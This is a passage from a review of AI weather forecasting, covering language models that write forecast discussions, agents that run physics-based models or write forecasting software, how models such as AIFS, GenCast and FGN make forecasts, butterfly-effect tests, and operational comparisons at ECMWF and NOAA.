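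These scores also don't measure operational forecasting skill, because both the starting states and the correct answers come from ERA5. Stormer was trained on ERA5 too, so questions about a year such as 2003 may cover weather in its training data.

### Turning a forecast into text

The comparison is easier to set up for text, because the forecast can stay fixed while the writer changes. Each local office of the US National Weather Service publishes Area Forecast Discussions, in which a meteorologist explains why the weather should develop as forecast. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) paired each of 7,732 discussions, issued by 13 offices between January and April 2026, with output from Google's AI weather model WeatherNext 2. They trained a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on discussions from 11 of the offices and tested it on 1,033 from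 the other two, Boston and Morristown, Tennessee.

The main training method was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each draft and the model learns to write drafts that score higher. The program gave points for a temperature near WeatherNext's, the right wind direction and pressure pattern, and the headings and vocabulary of a real discussion. The score for professional style rose from 0.318 to 0.619, and the score for staying faithful to the input rose from 0.881 to 0.940. The model's text still included about 14 percent of the meteorologist's numbers.

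The two scores that improved measure roughly what the training rewarded. The style score counts how many of 11 technical words, such as "trough" and "advection", the two texts share. The faithfulness score gives full marks for temperature if any number in the text is within 3 degrees Fahrenheit of WeatherNext's value, so a draft that mentions many temperatures will usually pass. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility because the temperature reward was already at its maximum at the first training step. No human forecaster graded the texts.

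The 14 percent figure is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The model received a single six-hour forecast step, while meteorologists describe up to a week of weather, so most of their numbers weren't in its input. The meteorologists also used other forecasts, so a discussion that followed WeatherNext exactly could disagree with theirs and still be right. None of the three scores compares the text with the weather that followed, so they can't measure forecasting skill.

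Another difficulty is how to present a forecast to a language model. In the Shipping Forecast experiment, by the Met Office and Amazon, Steele and colleagues turned 24 hourly maps of each quantity into a one-second clip and trained a model that accepts video to write the bulletin from it. A model that read a text summary of the numbers did better, with a word-match score of 62 percent against 52. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the summaries used the high and low ends of the range of forecasts, chosen from an earlier Met Office calibration, whereas the video showed only the middle value.

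The video model mainly went wrong by leaving words out. For visibility, 89 percent of the words it wrote matched the meteorologists' text, but it produced only half of the words they used. A good score can hide a dangerous omission of this kind. Suppose the official text is "Southwesterly 5 to 7, occasionally gale 8" and the model writes "Southwesterly 5 to 7". All four of its words are correct and it misses three, which gives

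$$\frac{2\times 4}{2\times 4+0+3}=73\text{ percent}$$

That is well above the average of either system, but the missing words are the ones about the gale. Neither version was compared with a rule-based program, which would be a natural alternative for a bulletin with such a rigid format. Steele and colleagues accept that rules can do this conversion, but argue that a weather service would have to maintain a separate program for each product.

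### Running a physics-based model

Language-model agents can also run NWP models. *TianJi* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connected a group of agents to the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), a physics-based model that scientists use for regional weather. One agent plans the experiment, and others prepare the input data, set up the model, run it and analyse the output. In one experiment of about 55 minutes, the agents fixed three errors without human help. One was a mismatch in the number of vertical levels, which they corrected from 32 to 34 before restarting.

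That experiment tested an idea about squall lines, which are long bands of thunderstorms. Rain evaporating under the storms creates a pool of cold air that spreads along the ground, and its front edge lifts warm air into new storms. The hypothesis was that dry soil ahead of the storms strengthens this front edge, making the squall line move faster and last longer. In the dry-soil run, the cold pool was weaker, 1.21 degrees colder than its surroundings compared with 1.52 in the control run, and the squall line broke into fragments. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the results strongly validate the hypothesis, arguing that drier air made the front edge more effective at lifting.

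A second experiment raised the sea-surface temperature by 2 degrees under Typhoon In-fa, which struck China in July 2021, to see whether the storm would move further north. The simulated storm was more intense and moved at most 0.34 degrees of latitude, or about 38 kilometres, further south, though the same paper elsewhere gives the shift as roughly 280 kilometres. Each conclusion rests on one pair of runs. Small changes in the starting conditions could also move a typhoon by tens of kilometres, so an ensemble would have been a better test.

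The agents therefore did well at the engineering, where a wrong setting stops the program and produces an error message, and much less well at interpretation, where mistakes produced no error message. WRF computed all the weather in these experiments, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare its output with observations. An agent that runs WRF can save a scientist days of work, but it can improve the forecast only by choosing better settings or input data.

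### Writing the forecasting software

A coding agent could contribute far more by building the forecasting model itself. The best evidence comes from disease forecasting. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), by Aygün and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, a computer scores it on past data, and the language model revises the most promising versions. In a test on past COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US, the system's error was 11 percent lower than that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which combines forecasts from many research teams.

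Most of that advantage came from the AI-written program using corrected hospital figures, while the CDC ensemble had to use the early ones. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the latest count available on forecast day can be badly wrong. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) sorts the cases by the size of the correction. The program had no advantage where the last count changed by 1 percent or less, but its error was 31 percent lower than the ensemble's where the count changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 cases accounted for a fifth of the total gain.

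A live test avoids the problem because nobody has the corrected figures yet. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from an improved version, submitted in real time during the 2025–26 season. An ensemble of machine-written models matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus. According to Bracher and Funk, the machine-written ensemble topped the leaderboard for all three. This is good evidence that language models can write competitive forecasting software when given a clear score to improve.

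The same problem exists in weather, because ERA5 includes observations that arrive too late for a live forecast. An agent that tested thousands of designs on ERA5 could choose ones that exploit those observations. With that many tests, some designs will also score well by luck. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper of August 2026, Shin warns that coding agents make it easier to try many versions of a model and harder to see how many the researcher tried. If 20 useless versions each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

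As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published case of a coding agent building a global weather model that competes with the AIFS or WeatherNext. The closest work is *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), in which an agent built models for eight Earth-observation tasks, one of them using SEVIR, a collection of satellite and radar images of US storms. None of the tasks involved forecasting the global atmosphere. In each task, the agent's model beat a published method based on the same pretrained network. On a land-cover task, the researchers also gave the published method the agent's resources. Its two versions scored 69.8 and 70.1, compared with 71.6 for the agent's model, on a 100-point measure of how well predicted areas overlap the true ones. The agent's design therefore added at least 1.5 points.

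A smaller experiment shows that an agent may get stuck on the details of how a model was trained. *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (2026) describes how a coding agent tried to rebuild two published neural networks that approximate how cloud droplets merge into rain. With expert guidance, it reproduced the simpler one closely. Its copy of the other, SuperdropNet, behaved similarly but was less accurate when run forward on its own output, because the agent could not recover every detail of the training schedule, which gradually lengthens the run from 1 step to 25. Many AI weather models also train on progressively longer forecasts, and each training attempt takes much more computing for a global model than for a small cloud scheme or a disease forecast.

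That cost may explain why no agent-built weather model has appeared, or companies may be using coding agents for parts of their models without publishing the details. Dueben and colleagues expect agents that write code to change how weather centres develop their models. The language model would not be needed to run the forecast. In *NeoResearch* (2026), for example, a language model designs small networks for predicting series of numbers, and those networks then forecast without it. A weather model built this way would still be a specialised model, and its forecasts would face the same tests as those of GraphCast or the AIFS.

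## How do specialised AI weather models make a forecast?

A specialised AI weather model predicts a few hours ahead at a time. It uses each prediction as the input for the next until it reaches day 10 or 15. ECMWF has two versions of its model. AIFS Single makes one forecast, and AIFS ENS makes an ensemble of forecasts.

### One six-hour step, repeated

For a forecast starting at noon, AIFS Single receives the analyses for 06:00 and noon on a grid with points about 30 kilometres apart, along with the terrain height, time of day and incoming sunlight (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). The two analyses let the network take account of how the weather is changing.

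The network first condenses the 542,080 grid points to 40,320. Sixteen layers then update each coarse point with information from the region around it, and a final part converts the result into values for 18:00 on the full grid. The network does this through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, without solving equations of motion. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters.

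The network makes the midnight forecast from the noon analysis and its own forecast for 18:00. After that, both inputs are its own forecasts. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

Each step adds a new error and also changes the error carried over from the step before. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) gives an approximate rule:

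$$e_t \approx \varepsilon_t + J\,e_{t-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is the total error after step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is the new error from that step, and $J$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to a change in its input. In a real model, $J$ is a very large table of numbers, but a single number is enough to illustrate the effect. If every six-hour step adds 0.1 degrees and enlarges the existing error by a fifth, the error is 0.1 degrees after six hours, 0.22 after twelve and 0.54 after a day. After two days it is 1.65 degrees, about twice the 0.8 degrees that eight errors of 0.1 would total if they did not grow.

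*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind AIFS ENS, describes another way that errors build up. The AIFS computes the change over six hours and adds it to the earlier state. To move a small storm, the change must exactly cancel the storm at its old position. If it cancels only 95 percent, a faint copy stays behind and enters the next step. Lang and colleagues reduced the problem by smoothing the earlier state onto a much coarser grid before adding the change, so that small features no longer carried over automatically.

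### Training on ERA5 and on recent analyses

In the first stage of training, the network might receive the ERA5 states for midnight and 06:00 on a day in 1990 and predict the state at noon. Software compares the prediction with ERA5's noon state and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared error. For AIFS Single, ECMWF made 260,000 such adjustments, each based on 16 examples from 1979 to 2022.

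The second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the network about 7,900 more times. It uses ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 because live forecasts start from such analyses, not from ERA5. Fine-tuning also teaches the network to work from its own imperfect output. The network forecasts one step ahead at first, and the engineers gradually lengthen the forecast to 12 steps, or 72 hours. The two stages together take about three days.

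The drawback is that the network adapts to analyses made by particular versions of the IFS. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report that near-surface temperature errors rose by up to 20 percent when ECMWF started the first operational version of the AIFS from a new IFS version's analyses. ECMWF fixed most of this by fine-tuning AIFS v2 on about six months of trial analyses from the new IFS. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because the trial data included little winter weather with sea ice.

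### Why squared error weakens storms

Like RMSE in the cold front example, training on squared error rewards a middle value that will not occur. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances. The wind will reach 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast that puts the storm in the first town is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is off by 20 in both towns, because it shows a storm that isn't there and misses the real one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The average squared error is

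$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20^2=200$$

A forecast of 20 in both towns is always off by 10, so its squared error is 100. Training therefore favours this forecast, even though it understates the storm's strength.

The smoothing increases with lead time, because the storm's position becomes less certain. Choi and Hong (2026) show this for a deep storm over the Southern Ocean in May 2020, in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*. Three models that give a single forecast, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, produced wind maps that were smoother than the real winds at day 5, and smoother still at day 10. Training on long forecasts can make this worse. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports that training a version of the AIFS on its own output up to 72 hours ahead weakened variations even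 in patterns more than about 1,900 kilometres across.

A blurred forecast is useful as an average but a poor guide to how strong a storm could become. Running the same model from many slightly different starting points doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting ensembles tend to have too little spread, as Lang and colleagues note.

### Two ways to keep storms sharp

The solution is to train a model to produce several different, realistic forecasts instead of their average. GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model, does this with diffusion, a method used in many image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to a real weather state and teach the network to remove the noise, given the two preceding weather states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it over many passes until a weather map remains. In the storm example, the starting noise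 would determine whether the map shows the storm in the first town or the second.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes a model that makes 15-day forecasts in 12-hour steps. The model's main disadvantage is that each step needs many passes through the network. On one GPU, Choi and Hong measured 37.5 minutes for a single GenCast ensemble member, compared with 62 seconds for NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and 36 seconds for their own model, Astra. Both faster models need only one pass per step.

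The faster models use the second method, which is to train directly on CRPS. For each example, the network makes a small ensemble, often only two members, and training reduces its score. With members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outcome $y$, the version used in training is

$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

This "fair" CRPS has a larger second term than the ordinary CRPS, to correct for the small size of the ensemble. The table gives this score for the wind in the first town. In the last row, each member independently has a 50 percent chance of showing the storm there.

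| Two-member forecast | Average score if the storm hits | Average score if it misses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both members 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Each member 30 or 10 at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A blurred forecast no longer scores best in training, which now rewards ensemble members that are each sharp and that differ from one another as much as the real uncertainty warrants.

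The fair score can miss a large error. If one of the two members is exactly right, the score's two terms cancel, and the other member can take any value without worsening the score, even a wind of 1,000 metres per second. Networks often train with low-precision numbers, which makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore mix in 5 percent of the ordinary CRPS.

Random numbers make the ensemble members differ. AIFS ENS feeds several separate random numbers into its network at each of the 40,320 coarse grid points. Its members also start from slightly different states, which come from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In maps of a ten-day wind forecast, Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring in the ensemble members, while the model trained on squared error had lost small-scale detail.

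### Noise in the network's parameters

Google DeepMind's functional generative networks (FGN) vary the network itself. As Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, explain, the computer draws 32 random numbers for each member at each six-hour step and uses them to shift the network's parameters:

$$\theta=\theta^*+\Delta\,\epsilon$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the trained parameters, $\epsilon$ contains the 32 random numbers, and $\Delta$, also learned in training, determines how far each random number moves each parameter.

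As a simplified example, suppose one parameter controls how fast storms move east. Its trained value is 1.0, and a random number of +1 raises it to 1.2, while −1 lowers it to 0.8. The storm moves further in six hours with the higher value and less far with the lower one. The network uses the same parameter everywhere on the globe, so the storm's wind, pressure and rain move together. Real parameters rarely have such a clear meaning, but the network also uses them everywhere.

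This matters because the CRPS in training scores each place and quantity separately. In the storm example, a model could decide at random and separately for each town. A quarter of its members would then have a storm in both towns and a quarter in neither, although the storm always hits exactly one. Its average CRPS for each town would still match that of a model whose members each put the storm in exactly one town. FGN produces about 87 million output values per step from only 32 random numbers, and Alet and colleagues suggest that this makes learning how the values vary together the easiest way to score well everywhere.

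The paper offers this as an explanation, not a proof, but tests support it. FGN's CRPS was on average 8.7 percent lower than GenCast's when computed on area averages instead of single points, and 4.8 percent lower for wind speed, which depends on two separately predicted components.

An anonymous referee of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a paper on DeepMind's use of the method, still doubted that point-by-point scoring would give physically correct patterns of uncertainty, and warned that errors might build up in long forecasts. Alet and colleagues report two broadly similar faults. Some humidity maps contained a faint honeycomb pattern that matched the network's internal grid, possibly because 32 random numbers constrain the output too tightly. One training run also produced several unstable forecasts, so the researchers discarded it and trained a replacement.

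The full FGN system uses four networks, trained separately from different random starting parameters. The 32 random numbers represent uncertainty about the weather, and the differences between the four networks represent uncertainty about the model. In the tests, each network made 14 of the 56 ensemble members.

Other developers have changed the training score instead. AIFS v2 trains its ensemble with a score that takes several spatial scales into account. Choi and Hong also compare forecasts using features that Astra extracts from them, each combining several quantities and neighbouring places. In a smaller version of the model, this lowered CRPS by 3 percent for the same training time.

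### Hybrids of physics and machine learning

Some models keep the physical equations and use a neural network for the parts that physics-based models handle least well. In Google's NeuralGCM, a conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air, as in NWP. A neural network supplies the effects of radiation and of processes too small for the grid, such as thunderstorms and cloud formation. The developers trained the network together with the solver on five-day forecasts, so that it learned to correct the errors that arise when the two run as one system (Selz and Craig, 2026, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). The drawbacks are that the solver needs one-hour steps to stay stable and that NeuralGCM's finest grid is about 0.7 degrees, nearly three times as coarse as that of most AI models.

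Another kind of hybrid runs a complete physics-based model but continually pulls its largest weather patterns towards an AI forecast. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* does this with a special version of the AIFS, and only for patterns more than about 1,900 kilometres across. The physics-based model computes everything smaller without this adjustment. The AI model can therefore use a grid spacing of about 120 kilometres, and its blurring of small features does no harm.

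### Do small errors grow as they should?

A model can predict next week's weather well without behaving like an atmosphere in other respects. One test uses the butterfly effect. Theory and detailed simulations suggest that in a real atmosphere, very small errors grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales, which limits useful forecasts to about two weeks.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather against ICON, a German physics-based model. Both made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, using starting states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's analyses. They measured the spread among the forecasts by adding the variances of the two horizontal wind components about 9 kilometres up. In ICON, the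 spread grew enormously within hours. In Pangu-Weather, it only tripled in three days and ended about 100,000 times too small.

Pangu-Weather did much better when the starting differences were as large as the current uncertainty in initial conditions. After three days, its spread was about half of ICON's, with a broadly similar pattern.

If tiny errors grew slowly, forecasts could be extended indefinitely by reducing the starting error. For example, if errors always doubled once a day, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would gain ten days, and doing so again would gain ten more. In ICON, the gain shrinks as the starting errors get smaller, and Selz and Craig (2026) found a limit of 12 to 13 days by the measure they used.

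That second study covered six AI models, including Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. None reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast initial error growth. GraphCast came closest to ICON, but its errors grew almost evenly over the globe instead of where it was raining. This growth came from numerical noise. GPUs usually run these models with low-precision arithmetic, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. On ordinary processors, the fast growth vanished in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and weakened in GraphCast.

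Selz and Craig attribute the failure mainly to the training data. The errors in analyses are far larger than the differences in the experiment, so a network trained on analyses has no examples of how such small errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute it to the absence from the data of the small, fast processes that drive the growth. They trained twelve networks of the same design on a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow and 256 fast variables, whose exact state was known at all times. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

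The data contained no analysis errors, so missing detail alone can remove the butterfly effect. The missing detail may also help explain why AI models forecast so well. They learn the average influence of small processes on large weather patterns without reproducing the fast error growth that those processes cause.

Pangu-Weather allows a check on real weather data because its developers trained four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Normally the 24-hour network takes most of the steps, and the others fill in the hours between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew fast, much as in ICON, but the forecast stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. The one-hour network feeds its output back 24 times as often, so some of the lost skill probably comes from accumulated network errors. It also produced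 more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and its early error growth did not always coincide with rain. The experiment on the simplified system is therefore the cleaner evidence.

Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms daily forecasts. Today's starting errors are so large that they grow mainly by a different process, which AI models reproduce. The butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size, though it may already matter in rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America. The omission matters more for research, because current AI models would give a wrong estimate of how far ahead weather is predictable.

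### Energy, rain and the tropical circulation

Blurring removes energy from small weather features, so a sharp forecast should have about the right amount of energy at every scale. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, again from 26 June 2021. GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 had realistic energy even at small scales, but this energy changed incorrectly over time. In the physics-based ensemble, energy at the smallest scales compared fell over four and a half days, which Chen and colleagues interpret as energy moving to larger scales. In GenCast and AIFS ENS it rose, possibly because both models add random noise that is unrelated from one point to the next. The hybrid NeuralGCM showed the expected fall but had too little energy at small scales to begin with.

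This evidence comes from one starting date and a comparison with another model rather than with observations. The energy could also be falling because the physics-based ensemble starts from states with added small-scale disturbances that die away, whereas the AI models started from ERA5.

Other physical errors are easier to recognise. The AIFS that ECMWF ran before February 2025 sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes more rain from convection (showers and thunderstorms) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues corrected this by adding a last layer that turns negative rain into zero. For convective rain, the network now predicts a share of the total, which the layer limits to between 0 and 1 and then multiplies by the total. If the network's raw output for the share is 1.3 and the total is 8 millimetres, the layer cuts the share to 1 and gives 8 millimetres of convective rain.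 The change also improved rain forecasts, because any negative output now means no rain and the network no longer has to produce exactly zero. Moldovan and colleagues did not force the model to conserve mass or energy.

Clare and colleagues report that AIFS Single v2 forms the Hadley circulation correctly and with realistic strength, but that this did not directly improve the standard scores. The Hadley circulation is the large loop in which air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at high altitude, sinks in the subtropics and returns near the surface. In the previous version, vertical winds were too strong near the top of the atmosphere. Vertical winds are weak and seldom included in the standard scores, and the previous version's training deliberately gave them little weight. A model could therefore get the tropical circulation wrong and still rank well, so ECMWF has to check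 it separately.

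## Do specialised AI models beat operational forecasts in everyday weather?

The first strong evidence for AI forecasts came from tests on past weather. In 2023, GraphCast's developers reported in *Science* that it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 targets. A target is one quantity at one height and one lead time, such as the temperature at 1.5 kilometres three days ahead. In 2024, GenCast's developers reported in *Nature* that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 targets.

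Counts like these can mislead, because a win by 1 percent counts as much as a win by 20 percent. A model that forecasts temperature well for day 3 will also usually do so for day 4, so 1,320 targets amount to far fewer independent tests. Since 2025, weather centres have run AI models on schedule beside their physics-based systems, and the scores from those runs are better evidence of how the two compare in everyday weather.

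### The AIFS and the IFS at ECMWF

ECMWF launched two AI forecasting models in 2025, AIFS Single on 25 February and AIFS ENS on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that both beat their physics-based counterparts on most quantities, near the ground and higher up. In the medium range, errors were typically 5 to 15 percent lower. A reduction of that size would cut an average error of 2 degrees in a town's temperature forecast to between 1.7 and 1.9. Rain forecasts improved by about 10 percent, a gain of half a day to a day of lead time, so the AIFS forecast for day 5 was about as good as the physics-based IFS forecast for day 4 or 4.5.

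The AIFS also made fewer very large temperature errors, especially in calm winter weather, when cold air settles near the ground. A committee of ECMWF's member states noted that AIFS forecasts for a given day changed less from one run to the next. The AIFS placed tropical cyclones more accurately than the IFS but made them too weak.

The AIFS achieved this lead while the IFS was improving. ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved the IFS's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. That was the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011, but it was smaller than much of the AIFS's lead.

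*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) gives the most detailed scores, comparing the AI and physics-based ensembles from March 2024 to March 2025. The AIFS ensemble was up to 25 percent better on some upper-air scores. For more than eight of those twelve months, however, the physics-based ensemble used the IFS version that ECMWF replaced in November 2024.

About 16 kilometres up, the AIFS ensemble's temperature forecasts were worse than the physics-based ones. On a map, a forecaster would also notice the odd pressure values that could develop around mountains and the unrealistically cold Red Sea that sometimes appeared after day 7. In deserts, the model kept producing traces of rain, typically less than 0.1 millimetres in six hours. Over a 15-day forecast, these could add up to as much as 6 millimetres in a place that received no rain.

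ECMWF upgraded the IFS and AIFS together on 12 May 2026 because the old AIFS lost accuracy when it started from the new IFS's analyses. AIFS ENS v2 added snow cover and 11 ocean-wave variables, which gave ECMWF its first operational AI wave forecasts. These additions narrow the gap in output that Dueben and colleagues pointed out, but the model's grid spacing is still about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system.

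### Why the choice of truth matters

Developers usually score forecasts against an analysis, which is an estimate of the actual weather across the whole grid. An analysis starts from a short physics-based forecast, so it keeps some of that forecast's errors where observations are sparse.

Suppose the true temperature somewhere over the ocean is 10.0 degrees. The IFS tends to run warm there, and there are few observations to correct it, so the analysis is also too warm, at 10.6. The day before, the IFS had forecast 11.0 and an AI model had forecast 9.6. The IFS forecast is closer to the analysis, with an error of 0.4 degrees compared with 1.0 for the AI model, but the AI forecast is closer to the true temperature, with an error of 0.4 compared with 1.0 for the IFS.

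This kind of effect probably explains why AIFS ENS could look less skilful than the physics-based ensemble at early lead times when Lang and Magnusson scored both against IFS analyses. The disadvantage disappeared when they used observations from weather stations and balloons instead. The loss at 16 kilometres only shrank when they used balloon observations, so at least part of it is real.

The dataset used as truth can also favour AI models, since most of them learn from ERA5 and many tests score forecasts against it. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) measures how well forecasts reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather events, with higher scores for better forecasts. The US Global Forecast System (GFS), a physics-based model, scored 26.82 against ERA5 and 30.33 against its own analyses, while the AI models scored between 35.51 and 46.03 against ERA5. Scoring the GFS against its own analyses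 therefore closed about two fifths of its gap with the weakest AI model, but the GFS still came last.

In other tests, the choice of reference data makes little difference. Choi and Hong scored their model, Astra, against ERA5, and scored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's own analysis. Astra had the better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on 560 of 570 targets. When they scored both against ERA5, Astra had the better CRPS on all 570.

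One remedy is to measure errors against each of several analyses. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of physics-based, AI and hybrid models, does this and weights the analyses equally. It also includes forecasts started from each centre's own data and from ECMWF's, which helps separate the quality of a model from the quality of its starting data.

Another remedy is to use observations, which don't depend on any forecast model. But weather stations are dense in Europe and North America and scarce over oceans, deserts and much of the tropics. A station also measures one spot, while a 30-kilometre model predicts something closer to the average over a square that size.

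### Wind at 9,246 weather stations

That last difference matters for wind near the ground, because a hill or a row of buildings can change the wind within a few hundred metres. Two researchers at the University of Debrecen who did not help build either system compared wind forecasts from the operational AIFS and IFS ensembles at 9,246 stations worldwide from mid-September to the end of November 2025 (Kocsis and Baran, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). The IFS was better at every lead time from 1 to 15 days, and the CRPS of the AIFS was about 4 percent worse.

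Neither ensemble was good in raw form. Both had a worse CRPS than a forecast made simply from each station's 50 most recent readings. Kocsis and Baran then applied a statistical correction of the kind weather services use. It replaces the ensemble with a bell-shaped curve, cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative. The centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the curve depend on the ensemble's mean $\bar f$ and variance $S^2$:

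$$\mu=a+b^2\bar f,\qquad \sigma^2=c^2+d^2S^2$$

A computer finds $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ separately for each station and lead time, using the previous 60 days. At a sheltered station where the ensemble usually forecasts 8 metres per second and the instrument measures 6, the computer might find $a=0$ and $b^2=0.75$. A later forecast of 12 would then become 9. If the readings vary more than the ensemble predicts, larger values of $c$ or $d$ widen the curve.

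After correction, the physics-based IFS and the AI-based AIFS were both significantly better than the baseline of recent readings up to day 11, and most of the gap between them closed. The IFS kept a significant lead only for the first four days and at day 15. The AIFS was slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but the difference was not statistically significant. For wind at a particular place, correcting the forecast made more difference than choosing between the AI model and the physics-based one.

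Other evidence on wind is mixed. Lang and Magnusson also found the IFS better at stations, but ECMWF's member states reported that the AIFS forecast wind better, especially over Europe and flatter land. Kocsis and Baran tested a single autumn and the first version of AIFS ENS. They suggest that ECMWF's earlier test of the model may have been more favourable to the AIFS because it used a different period and mix of stations. A finer grid may also help the IFS.

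### NOAA's AI models and its hybrid ensemble

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single forecast, and NOAA built it by training GraphCast further on NOAA's own analyses. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts, and HGEFS combines those with the 31 forecasts of NOAA's physics-based Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS).

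According to NOAA (2025), a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 percent of the computing resources of the GFS. AIGFS improved on the GFS for many large-scale weather features but was worse at forecasting how strong tropical cyclones would become. Independent confirmation is limited. *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, by Shi, Bentley and colleagues on NOAA's own verification team, reports that AIGFS had a smaller temperature bias over the United States and a significantly better anomaly correlation for geopotential height, which measures how well a forecast places the highs and lows that steer the weather. Regular operational checks began on 16 June 2026, and the results are public.

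The claim for AIGEFS is less clear. NOAA first says it adds 18 to 24 hours of skill over GEFS, so its day 6 forecast would be about as good as the GEFS forecast for day 5. Later in the announcement, NOAA calls its skill "comparable to the operational GEFS". Both statements could be true if the extra day applies only to some quantities, but NOAA doesn't specify which. NOAA also lists the ensemble's range of outcomes as something to improve. AIGEFS uses 9 percent of the computing resources GEFS does.

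HGEFS beat both of its parts on most major measures. Forecasts that make different mistakes partly cancel each other's errors when combined. If two forecasts have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the RMSE of their average is

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{average}}=\text{RMSE}\times\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two forecasts each have an RMSE of 2.0 degrees and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has an RMSE of 1.79, but averaging gains nothing if the correlation is 1. Two versions of the same model tend to make similar errors, so a physics-based model and an AI model make a better pair.

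HGEFS also has twice as many members as either part, which by itself lowers CRPS. For a well-calibrated ensemble, though, doubling the size from 31 to 62 reduces the expected CRPS by only about 1.6 percent. NOAA's announcement gives no figure for the hybrid's lead, so it is impossible to tell how much of it came from mixing the two kinds of model.

The hybrid HGEFS needs 9 percent more computing than GEFS alone, because NOAA has to run both GEFS and the AI members. That is a small increase for a forecast better than either produces alone, but HGEFS is evidence for using AI alongside physics-based models rather than instead of them.

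An AI model saves time and energy where it runs alone. Kocsis and Baran put the AIFS at about ten times the speed of the IFS and roughly a thousandth of its energy use. Such comparisons usually leave out the computing needed to train the model and, for models that start from an analysis, to produce that analysis. A weather centre can use the saved computing to run more ensemble members or more frequent forecasts, both of which can improve the forecast.

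### The newest global models

The strongest results of autumn 2026 come from WeatherNext 3, which Google runs every hour. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's operational forecasts with those of AIFS ENS v2 between 1 July and 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was better on every upper-air quantity, with a CRPS about 10 percent lower on average in the first week. Its developers ran the test, which covers only six weeks of one season. But AIFS ENS v2 was the current version of the leading public AI ensemble, so this is a harder comparison than most.

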